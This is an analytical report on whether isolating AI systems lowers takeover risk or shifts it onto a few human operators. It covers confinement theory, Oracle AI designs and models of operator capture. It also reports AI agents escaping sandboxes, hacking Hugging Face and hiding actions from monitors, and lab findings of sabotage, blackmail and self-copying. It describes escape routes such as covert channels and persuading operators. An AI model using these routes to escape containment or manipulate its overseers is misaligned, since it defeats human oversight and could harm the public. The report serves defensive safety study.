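# Isolated AI and its few human operators: does isolation reduce takeover risk or move it?

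## What isolation closes, and why people remain

AI isolation, which researchers also call containment, confinement or boxing, means cutting an AI system off from outside networks, outside users and tools that act on the world. Developers consider it as a defence against misaligned AI, meaning a system that acts on goals its developers or users did not intend. The worst outcome considered here is takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control of a state or of the world against the will of the people in it. A system with no way to reach the outside cannot seize anything there, but people build such systems to use their output, so somebody has to read it. These readers are the system's operators, the people with the authority to question it, read its answers or pass them on. If isolation leaves only a handful of operators, each one may matter more, both as a judge of what leaves the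 facility and as a possible target of persuasion. It is therefore not obvious whether isolation lowers the chance of takeover or moves the danger onto those few people.

So far, misalignment has mostly been found in the laboratory. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lists sabotage, blackmail and attempts by models to copy themselves elsewhere among the behaviours researchers have observed. It adds that a model's behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not necessarily carry over to ordinary use, though a few anomalies have appeared there too.

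In computer security, an air gap is physical isolation that leaves a machine "fully cut off from the internet and outside networks", as Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* defines it. A sandbox is a software enclosure that restricts a program on a machine that may still be connected to outside networks. In government secrecy, a clearance is official permission to see secret information, which a government grants after a background investigation. A compartment is a body of secrets that a person with the right clearance still may not see until the people in charge of it add that person to a list.

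### The channels of an ordinary system

A channel is any route by which a system's output can change something outside its own computers. A widely deployed assistant has many channels. The table lists the main ones and how a well-built air gap, with no outside users and no tools, affects each.

| Channel | How output reaches the world | Under isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public users | Large numbers of people read answers and act on them | Closed |
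| Tools | The system sends messages, places orders or runs other software and machines | Closed |
| Network access | The system contacts outside computers directly | Closed, if the gap holds |
| Code that other people run | Programmers install software that the system wrote | Closed, unless an operator carries the code out |
| Side effects of computing | Radio emissions or timing reveal something to a nearby receiver | Open without shielding |
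| Operators | A person reads the output, then speaks, decides or acts | Open |

Isolation closes most of the routes on the list, which is a large gain. An answer that would have reached a million strangers now reaches nobody outside the building, and a program that would have run on thousands of machines runs on none. But if the facility exists to produce software, the software has to leave eventually, on a disk or in a report, and the person who takes it out reopens the route for code. Much the same is true of a drug design or a military plan. In these cases isolation leaves the route in place but puts a person in control of what passes through it.

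An air gap also does not close every route it is meant to close. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out requirements for a container in which developers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of a human mind, when its abilities and motives are unknown. The container should block unintended inputs and outputs, protect logs from tampering, shut the system down when a check fails, make every run repeatable, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep parallel experiments from communicating. Disconnecting the machine helps with the first of these and does little for the others. Even then, some unintended inputs and outputs remain possible, because staff may plug something in to get round a technical nuisance, and a program could in principle modulate the radio signals that a computer gives off.

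The requirement about logs matters to operators because a programmer who opens a debugger to see what the system is doing needs the display to show the real computation. If the system can alter the display, the programmer is mistaking another message from the system for an independent view of its computation. Babcock and colleagues concluded that no software then available met all their requirements, but that developers could build an adequate container by layering existing techniques and adding a few new ones.

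### Why somebody has to read the output

Even if engineers do all this and the container is perfect, the human channel in the last line of the table remains. A person reads the output and then speaks, decides or acts, and engineers cannot shield that channel without defeating the purpose of the machine.

The difficulty predates modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run a stranger's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. The program could leak data in obvious ways, such as writing a file that the owner later collects or sending the owner a message. It could also encode data less obviously in the figures on the bill, because the owner must receive a copy. A strict format for bills cuts that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. A program can also vary how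 heavily it loads the computer, so that a second program can read a message by measuring the machine's speed. Information theory implies that any nonzero effect, however faint, is enough to get the message through with a suitable code, though perhaps very slowly.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. The rule is sufficient, but he called it "quite impractical" because it forbids even routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. He proposed instead to identify the channels one by one and let the customer specify what goes into each. Where that took too many resources, he proposed limiting how much information a channel could carry.

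All of these rules exempt the caller. Lampson defined confinement as preventing a program from transmitting information to any program *except its caller*, because the caller is the one who wanted the answer. He recognised that the program could also injure the caller by failing to do what its owner advertised, and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He noted that a cheated customer at least holds the wrong output as evidence. That evidence is less useful with an isolated AI, because people consult a system more capable than themselves on questions where they cannot easily recognise a wrong answer. The injury that Lampson set aside is therefore the one that matters most here.

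In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers extended the problem to machines more intelligent than people. He described a "leakproof" version of the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Developers would raise the new systems inside a simulated world, watch them, and let nothing out until they were satisfied that the systems were benign. Chalmers then argued that this ideal undermines itself. A system that has no effect on people is of no use to them, and even observing it lets information out. People also decide whether to release the system, so anything that influences them can affect that decision. He concluded that developers would also have to keep information about humans from leaking in, since a system that had read human texts could work out a good deal of human psychology. Today's language models are trained on human text, so they fail this condition before anyone uses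 them.

Chalmers argues that a useful system needs a reader, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would always escape through its reader. The first claim is more certain because it follows from what "useful" means. The second is a prediction about human weakness, and informal role-playing games in which one person plays the AI and another its keeper are weak evidence for it. Chalmers made that prediction about machines far beyond human ability. He thought confinement would be imperfect for early machines but still worth having.

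In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the design that remains once the other channels are closed. They called it Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke reduced its central difficulty to a small formal model. In the model, the box is perfect and the Oracle chooses one output from a set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}, where e is an answer that would eventually lead to its release. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an Oracle that maximises reward chooses e.

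The whole result depends on the assumption that some such answer exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't try to prove this. They make the assumption deliberately pessimistic, reasoning that a design that survives an arbitrarily clever Oracle will also survive a weaker one. The model can therefore be used to test designs, but it isn't evidence of how readily real operators give way.

### Designs that shrink the output

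Under this model, one remedy is to remove e from the system's options, and another is to make e worth nothing to the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke developed both to try to make an Oracle useful without a dangerous human channel.

The low-bandwidth Oracle rules out e. Operators write a list of permitted answers, and the system can only point to one of them. A list of N answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit and a choice from 1,024 options carries at most 10. The system cannot argue or reassure, because readers never see a sentence it wrote.

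Such an Oracle can still be useful. In one of the paper's examples, the list holds the companies on a stock exchange, and the implicit question is which share will do best over the next week. If the chosen share ranks r among N companies, the system receives a reward of (N − r)/(N − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The question can also be vaguer, such as which of several research projects to fund. The operators then fund the Oracle's choice along with another project they pick at random, and the reward depends on how much better the Oracle's choice turns out.

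A system that can only choose from a list is much less useful. It can rank projects somebody has already thought of, but it cannot propose a new one or explain its ranking. Babcock and colleagues thought that limiting a system to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but would also "severely hamper" its usefulness and make it harder to study.

Repeated use also reduces the safety. A hundred choices from a list of 1,000 carry nearly 1,000 bits, as much as a message of about 125 characters at eight bits each. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, operators are confident that any five-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half comes from a safe list, but nobody has established that every combination is safe, and two Oracles that both gain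 from release have a reason to cooperate. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, and building Oracles that pursue only the reward for the current answer. This limits the method to problems that people can split into parts and verify one at a time.

Limiting the length of an AI's messages does not limit their consequences. A single "yes" to the question of whether a missile warning is genuine could matter more than many long reports. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise a version of this problem when they warn against questions where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Restricting the Oracle to a fixed list of answers is therefore only as safe as the most dangerous action operators would take in response to one of them.

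The other remedy, the counterfactual Oracle, allows answers of any length and makes escape worthless. In most runs the system writes its answer, shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. In a few runs, which chance selects, nobody ever reads the answer. The authors call this an erasure. An automated system waits until the facts come in, compares them with the hidden answer and pays out a reward. In symbols, the reward is

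R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the true expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Since the system earns something only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by writing an answer that would work on a reader. Its best policy is to report what it expects F to be in a world where the answer stays hidden.

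Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a toy version, training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In the erasure runs, where nobody saw the prediction, company number i earned 26 − i. In the public runs, it earned 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction. A company that would have earned 6 with no public forecast therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. As the design implies, the network's error fell to zero in the erasure runs but stayed above zero in the public ones, because it had learned to predict profits without the effect of its own forecasts. An Oracle scored on the public outcome would do best by announcing 10.5 for that company, since 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because announcing it raised the company's profit by 75 per cent.

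This safeguard again greatly limits the Oracle's usefulness. Operators can ask only about things that a machine can later measure without human judgement. Asking whether a treatment works yields a useful answer only if doctors actually run the trial when the answer is erased. If an answer is erased, operators must not ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and shape its answer accordingly. The forecasts also describe what would happen if nobody saw them, which limits their value to people who intend to act on them.

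A deeper problem is that the design assumes a system that cares about its score and about nothing beyond the end of the run. People read the full answer in the ordinary runs, so the human channel stays open, and the design removes only a motive for exploiting it. But a misaligned AI is by definition one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If training has left a system with a goal that extends past the shutdown, a reward of zero gives it no reason to leave its readers alone. The fixed list is more robust because it constrains a single answer whatever the system's goals are.

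Machine-checked proof offers a different kind of protection. A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a small program, a proof checker, can test every step. An isolated system could pass its proof to the checker, and the operators could learn only the verdict. Nobody would have to follow the system's reasoning or trust it, which comes close to the certification that Lampson thought was the only general remedy for a program that misperforms. But the method covers only what people can state as a theorem, which excludes questions such as whether a sanction will work or which of two drugs deserves a trial. People also have to write the theorem, and a flawless proof of the wrong theorem still passes. If the product is a program with a proof of correctness, the program itself has to leave the facility, and it may do anything the theorem doesn't rule out. The checker is also software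 that takes input from an untrusted source, and Babcock and colleagues raised the same worry about programs that process images.

These designs show that the human channel can be narrowed. A facility that wanted only verified theorems, or rankings of options that its staff had already judged harmless, could run with very little exposure. But the designs rule out what people would most want from an advanced system, such as explanations, plans, and ideas that nobody had thought of. Babcock and colleagues considered the stricter containment schemes of their day too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, and competition has not eased since. Projects are more likely to use a system that writes freely to a small number of readers.

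### Isolated is not the same as classified

Isolation concerns what a machine connects to, while classification concerns which people may see certain information. A project can have either without the other, so the arrangement need not be a secret government computer.

An isolated system can still be open to anybody. Hindustan Times describes language models from two Indian firms, released in November 2026 with government backing, that run without a network connection. One of the firms says its model will work on a phone with six gigabytes of memory. Isolating a model this way does not limit how many people can read its output, since a million people could each hold an air-gapped copy.

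The reverse case matters more for the argument about operators. A classified network can connect many sites and many thousands of people, all with clearances, and a model on it may have plenty of tools, data and users. Apollo Research reports that AI models now run on classified networks of the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, and that GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. The memorandum describes GenAI.mil agents as working with the department's most sensitive *unclassified* data, so this figure doesn't measure how many people use AI on secret networks. It does show how many people can use a restricted system.

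Apollo Research's concern fits this picture of wide access. It compares a model on such a network to an insider, a person whose legitimate access allows them to do harm, and points out that most rules against insider threats refer only to humans. A model with access to secret files, connected systems and cleared staff has most of the channels in the table above, even though its network is isolated and guarded. The argument that a few operators become decisive does not apply to such a model, because that argument requires both isolation and a short list of readers. In government, this would usually mean an air gap together with a compartment.

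### Why the question is current

AI isolation was mostly a subject for thought experiments and toy models until events in 2026 made it a practical concern. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) under evaluation at OpenAI got past the restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that OpenAI later said four services had been compromised. Security experts told him that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that testing may have to move into fully sealed environments.

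In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. In response, the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own containment systems. By the company's account, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but OpenAI found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

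OpenAI restarted training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

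In these accounts the agents got out through software flaws and configuration errors, without needing to persuade an operator. The incidents are good evidence that present systems will use the channels that isolation closes, and they strengthen the case for closing them. They provide no evidence about escape through human operators. They also do not count against air gaps, because the enclosures that failed were on machines that still had some path to the internet.

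Pressure to restrict people as well as AI systems grew towards the end of the year, mostly for reasons other than misalignment. In early December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had helped uncover weaknesses in the cryptography that protects internet traffic. The companies are now limiting access to that research and tightening security around their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, argued that protection against foreign intelligence services would require the companies to isolate their systems from external networks and let fewer employees see sensitive information. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) notes that this would slow development. Measures against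 theft would therefore leave isolated systems with few people overseeing them, which raises the question of whether isolation reduces takeover risk or moves it to the operators.

Governments have also moved toward secrecy. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was preparing secret safety measures with AI companies. In December, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models as something like "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin (2026), summarising his account in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models.

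Overseeing company models is still some way from a government building its own behind an air gap, as some proposals for a single national project envisage. A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no such project, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the project would need to be secret. The new public bodies with suggestive names have other purposes. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, for example, exists to protect American AI technology from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The equipment for isolated AI is openly on offer, however. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that the two companies now supply US agencies with models that the agencies can train on their own data and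 run on their own isolated machines.

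## The argument premise by premise, and the arithmetic of fewer operators

The argument that isolation moves the danger onto a few people has five premises:

1. Isolation closes the channels that do not pass through a person.
2. A useful system keeps a human channel.
3. The fewer operators there are, the more leverage each one has. Leverage is how much the outside world changes if the system wins over or misleads one particular operator.
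4. The system can influence operators enough to matter.
5. Vetting the operators and making them decide jointly do not offset this.

People who accept all five premises may still draw either of two conclusions. The strong one is that isolation only moves the risk, so takeover is as likely as before but now has to go through a handful of operators. An air gap would then be a waste of money. The weak one is that isolation lowers the risk, but by less than it seems to. In that case, the air gap is worth having, and its owners should put some of their effort into protecting the people who work inside it.

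The premises do not establish the strong conclusion by themselves, because none of them contains a quantity. The total risk stays the same only if the risk through operators grows by as much as the risk through networks, tools and the public shrinks. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 used software flaws and configuration errors, so the risk that isolation removes is probably not small. It is also a question of fact whether an attack moves to another route after the first is closed, which researchers call displacement. The weak conclusion is much easier to establish, because it holds if the risk through operators grows at all, or if most of the danger never came through the routes that isolation closed.

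### Which premises need evidence

Isolation closes the non-human channels almost by definition, but a given facility may not have achieved isolation. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws for *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* and reported that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. A facility with an air gap doesn't rely on such products to block the internet, but it still relies on them to keep the AI from tampering with the tests and monitors used on it.

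A useful system also keeps a human channel almost by definition, but the definition doesn't determine how wide that channel will be. Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to accept only measures that kept costs within the same order of magnitude, which would rule out the strictest limits on output. That forecast could be wrong.

The premise about leverage is partly arithmetic and partly a claim about institutions. If a system's total effect on the world stays fixed and passes through fewer people, the average effect per person must rise. But the average can rise without anyone gaining influence. Suppose 1,000 people use a system, and only ten hold positions where winning them over could lead to a takeover. Removing the other 990 multiplies the average leverage by 100, but the ten are as dangerous as before, and no risk has moved onto them. Isolation reduces risk very little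 here because the people it removed hardly mattered, which supports the weak conclusion and counts against the strong one.

An individual operator's leverage rises when a smaller staff leaves one person making decisions that several used to share, or leaves nobody to correct a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts something like this for a secret company project with White House involvement. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to call in outside experts because each one could leak. Nobody has publicly shown that such a project exists, but the prediction gives a reason for leverage to rise, which a lower headcount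 alone does not.

*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about national AI projects, emphasizes "meaningful single points of control" rather than the number of projects. A single project could, for instance, license many companies to adapt its models and sell access to them, which would spread some of the power. The same distinction applies inside a facility, where ten people who each control a different gate alone create ten single points of control, while a hundred people who can open a gate only by agreement create none.

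Whether a system can influence its operators enough to matter is an empirical question, and the answer must vary with the system. Babcock and colleagues thought that above some level of intelligence an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations with anyone, and that above a higher level people should handle even its log files with great care, but they did not say where either level lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that this influence would come more from a record of good advice than from salesmanship. An official whose AI adviser has been right many times has little reason to suspect the one claim that is false. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy doubted this for anything short of superintelligence, because human technical advisers also have slanted views and considerable influence, and nobody would call them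 "extremely persuasive".

The two sides disagree about how much politicians discount advice from a source with interests of its own. A human adviser's department and rivals are known, so politicians can correct for the adviser's slant more easily. The operators of a misaligned system may not know its aims, and so may not know which way to correct. But operators of an isolated system have presumably been told why it is isolated, while an ordinary politician with an AI assistant has had no such warning. Persuasion experiments can narrow this disagreement, though few involve people who expect the persuader to be hostile.

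The premise about vetting and joint decisions is also empirical, and here a small staff has an obvious advantage. Babcock and colleagues note that security training usually has to reach people throughout a large company, whereas an isolated system needs direct contact with very few people, whom the developers can screen and train carefully. They add that those few could face "extremely clever trickery". Screening and training lower the chance that a given operator gives way, while such trickery raises it.

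### Three kinds of leverage

Operators have leverage if they choose which outputs leave the facility, can grant the system access to something, or hold high office or advise someone who does. An operator may have only one of these powers.

Even junior staff can have a great deal of influence if they choose what leaves the facility. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run a single national project to build AGI. She points out that the technical teams working with the models will be the first to know about any new danger, so leaders depend on their reports. She therefore wants reports to be required at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a listed set of capabilities. Fixed triggers like these remove some of the discretion that would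 make an operator worth capturing.

Selection can also happen at a single point, even when many people write reports. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to rush urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could forward it to its final destination. In an AI project with the same arrangement, a misled person at the transmitting desk could hold back anyone's warning, while a misled author could hold back only their own.

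Granting access means connecting the system to a network, giving it tools or otherwise extending what it may do, which can reopen the channels that isolation closed. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse both the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. But a technician who maintains the machines may be able to make a connection that only the board has authority to approve. Babcock and colleagues warn that an action that releases a system can look harmless to someone who does not understand its technical significance, and that messages may reach such people even if they are not supposed to read the output. A list of authorised operators may therefore undercount the people who can grant access.

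An adviser or senior official can serve the system's aims without carrying a file out or connecting a cable. AI Futures Project expects everybody with access to ask the system for advice on matters from grand strategy to office politics. If a minister acts on a misleading analysis from the system, the government carries out the resulting decision. An adviser's or official's leverage depends on how likely others are to follow their advice. An analyst whom nobody listens to has very little, and a senior official who reads only a deputy's summary has passed much of it to the deputy.

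In a large organisation, different people usually hold these three powers. In a facility with ten staff, the person who selects the outputs may also maintain the machine and brief the minister. This merging of roles is the most convincing reason to think that a smaller staff gives individuals more leverage, but managers can at least partly prevent the merging.

### What happens when the number of operators falls

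A simple model can show how large these effects would have to be. The model was made for this report as an illustration, with invented inputs, so its results are not evidence of how likely takeover is in any real facility.

Capture is the state in which an operator serves the system's aims, knowingly or not. Suppose that capturing any one of N operators is enough for the system to succeed, and that it captures each of them independently with probability p. All N operators hold out with probability (1 − p)^N, so the risk is

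R = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, cutting the staff from 1,000 to ten lowers the risk from 63% to 1%, if nothing else changes.

The improvement would disappear if p rose from 0.1% to about 9.5% for each of the ten operators, or if p stayed the same and the harm from a capture grew about 63-fold. Smaller increases in both would also cancel it. If p rose tenfold to 1%, the risk with ten operators would be 9.6%, and the harm would then need to grow only 6.6-fold.

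A 95-fold rise in p looks hard to justify for people whom the developers have selected and warned, unless they also spend far more time with the system. A 63-fold rise in harm is easier to imagine. Suppose that capturing one of the ten would always lead to takeover. The improvement then disappears if a capture among the 1,000 would have led to takeover about 1.6% of the time. That figure is not absurdly low if most users in the organisation can neither connect the system to anything nor get a minister's attention. But if the 1,000 already included the ten powerful users, as in the earlier example, the harm per capture has risen only because the powerless users have gone, and the strong conclusion holds only if the remaining operators are individually more powerful than before.

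The formula also applies when every operator is loyal. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses it for people who all want to do good but misjudge an action. Each person's estimate of the action's value contains a random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50%. This effect is called the "unilateralist's curse", and in an isolated facility it would apply to operators who can each release an output on their own judgement.

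Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group's average judgement improves as the group grows, provided each member is more likely right than wrong and their errors are unrelated. But the most favourable judgement in the group gets worse, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is badly mistaken. So a larger staff makes bad releases more likely if any one operator can approve them, and less likely if a majority must approve them.

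People can also change their behaviour once they know others have the same power. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that following one's own impression is not an equilibrium, a pattern nobody has a reason to depart from. An individual's choice makes a difference only when nobody else acts, and if nobody else is acting, the others have probably seen something wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make people if the true values of possible actions are normally distributed around zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate of an action's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

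With those thresholds, a bigger group can be safer against honest mistakes even when any member can act alone, provided the members know about one another and adjust. A single operator goes ahead with an action worth −1 about 16% of the time. The chance that anyone goes ahead falls to 12% with two operators who use the right threshold, and to 9% with four. An operator in a staff of ten has less reason to hold back than one in a staff of 1,000, so p may be higher in the smaller staff for that reason alone. The calculation assumes that errors are random and unrelated, so a misaligned system would weaken the protection because it could push all the estimates in the same direction.

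Research on secrecy also takes time into account. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled a conspiracy that fails as soon as any one participant reveals it, and estimated the parameters from known scandals. In a study of supposed medical plots, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) put the chance that a given participant reveals the secret at 7.69 × 10⁻⁸ a week, or about four in a million a year. At that rate, a secret shared by 52,765 employees of public health bodies has an even chance of coming out within 171 weeks, and one shared by 886,640 employees of drug companies has an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks.

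These rates can't be used for p, because Grimes chose values that favoured the conspirators and his participants are not under pressure from a capable system they consult every day. The structure of his model still applies, however, so the risk accumulates for as long as the facility runs. If each operator has a 0.1% chance of capture per year, ten operators over ten years carry a 9.5% risk, the same as 100 operators over one year. Comparing staff sizes alone is misleading if the small facility is meant to run for decades and the large one for months.

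### More hours with fewer people

So far p has stayed the same as the staff shrank, except where a calculation deliberately raised it. In practice, the remaining operators may have to spend more time with the system. To allow for this, let

h = −ln(1 − p)

The risk formula then becomes R = 1 − exp(−N·h). When p is small, h is almost equal to it. A p of 0.1% gives an h of 0.001, and a p of 9.5% gives an h of 0.1. h is useful because it can be added across operators and over time. Two operators, each with an h of 0.05, together carry the same risk as one operator with an h of 0.1, and an operator's h over a year is the sum of the contributions from each hour of contact. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) gives the matching general formula for a rate that changes over time, 1 − exp(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) is the rate of failure at time t.

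If the total number of hours that people spend with the system stays fixed and is divided equally among the operators, a cut from 1,000 operators to ten gives each remaining operator 100 times as many hours. The change in risk depends on how h grows with those hours. The table starts from the earlier case, in which the risk with 1,000 operators is 63%, and assumes that h is proportional to hours raised to the power a.

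| Power a | Doubling an operator's hours multiplies h by | Risk with ten operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (hours make no difference) | 1 | 1% |
| 0.75 (diminishing returns) | 1.7 | 27% |
| 1 (h proportional to hours) | 2 | 63% |
| 1.25 (increasing returns) | 2.4 | 96% |

If h grows in proportion to contact time, the number of operators makes no difference to the total risk. Each of the ten has 100 times the contact time and therefore 100 times the risk, so the total is unchanged. The strong conclusion holds exactly in this case. With diminishing returns to contact time, fewer operators still means less total risk, and with increasing returns it means more.

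Nobody has measured this relationship for an isolated AI and its operators, and returns could plausibly diminish or increase. They would diminish if the operators who are going to give way do so early, or if the others learn the system's habits and become harder to fool. They would increase if trust builds up, as *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts. In its example, an official ignores the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, suffers the consequences, and listens more readily the next time. A system that waits until it has earned this trust would have very little effect in the early months and a large one later, so a short trial could make it look much safer than it is.

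A fair objection is that a capable system need not divide its efforts. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so each operator could have a copy's full attention whether there are ten operators or 1,000. Cutting staff then does not let the system concentrate more on each person who remains. In that case h does not depend on N, and the cut from 1,000 operators to ten lowers the risk from 63% to 1% after all.

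This objection is right about the system's attention, but the operators' hours are also limited. If ten people have to read what 1,000 people used to read, each of them is exposed for longer, however many copies are running. How much longer depends on how heavily the larger staff used the system. Suppose each of the 1,000 spent one hour a week with it. Ten operators would each need 100 hours a week to read as much, which is more than they will work. If they work 40 hours each and h is proportional to hours, the risk is 33%, about half the original risk and far more than the 1% calculated from headcount alone.

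Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 already spent ten hours a week with the system. Ten operators working 40 hours a week would then each have only four times as much exposure, and if h rises in proportion, the risk is 3.9%. It would return to 63% only if each doubling of an operator's hours multiplied h by ten. So the strong conclusion is much more plausible when a facility replaces many occasional users with a few full-time ones than when it shrinks a staff that was already full-time. In both cases people read less of the output than before, and the facility gains some of its safety by learning less from the system.

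### Requiring several operators to agree

A facility can also change the rule that capturing one operator is enough. Under joint consent, an output leaves or a permission changes only if two or more operators approve it. If any two of the N can do this together, the system needs at least two captures, and the risk is

R = 1 − (1 − p)^N − N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1)

With ten operators and p = 9.5%, the value at which the smaller staff no longer had any advantage, joint consent lowers the risk from 63% to about 25%. At p = 0.1%, it lowers the risk from 1% to about one in 22,000. Joint consent therefore reduces risk by a much larger factor when operators are well vetted than when they are easy to capture.

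The risk also depends on who may form the pair. Ten operators can make 45 different pairs, and the system needs only one pair. If the rules accept only two named people, the risk at p = 9.5% is p², or 0.9%. The drawback is that everybody, including the system, may know which two people count. The system can then spend all its time and effort on them, as it could with any other very small group.

All of these figures assume that the captures are independent, which is the least realistic part of the model. The operators of an isolated system all read the output of the same machine, so one false report that they all believe can defeat several safeguards at once. This is called a common-cause failure. In the essay on persuasive AI, the official sees half a dozen sources that confirm a false claim, and all of them trace back to the same AI. AI Futures Project considers a similar failure the most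 likely outcome of a secret project, in which the systems are misaligned but everyone in charge believes they are aligned. If ten operators share that belief, requiring two signatures, or even ten, offers no protection.

Suppose a common cause has a 5% chance of capturing all the operators at once, and that otherwise the system captures each operator independently with probability p = 9.5%. The table shows how the risk for ten operators changes with the number the system must capture.

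| Captures needed | Risk if all captures are independent | Risk with a 5% common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 6.0% |

Adding signatures reduces the risk quickly at first, but the common cause keeps it from falling below 5%, and signatures beyond the fourth reduce it very little. With the better-vetted staff at p = 0.1%, the 5% floor matters from the start. If only one operator has to be captured, the risk is about 6%, and five of those percentage points come from the common cause. A facility in that position would do better to look for information that does not come from the system than to add another signature or dismiss another operator.

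The common cause can also be a real event outside the system. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out and a German bomb seemed likely, he confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and his coauthors say set off the British atomic bomb project. A war or a rival's breakthrough could similarly change the minds of all the operators of an isolated system in the same week, and each might believe that the decision was their own.

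Lowering the floor usually means adding people or machines that do not share the operators' view. AI Futures Project suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to a company's internal models, and estimates that this kind of openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case. This is close to the opposite of isolation, and it would make a shared mistake much harder to sustain. It would also reopen a large human channel. Under the any-one-of-N rule that channel would be alarming, but it need not be if the outsiders can only study and criticise the system and cannot grant it anything.

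Another possibility is to compare the answers of several isolated systems. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes keeping several different superintelligences in separate boxes, and lists among its limitations the chance that at least one escapes. The arithmetic is the same as for operators. If each box has an independent 1% chance of failing, ten boxes have a 9.6% chance that at least one fails. The added risk may be worth accepting if the systems differ enough to expose one another's errors, but not if they share the same flaws.

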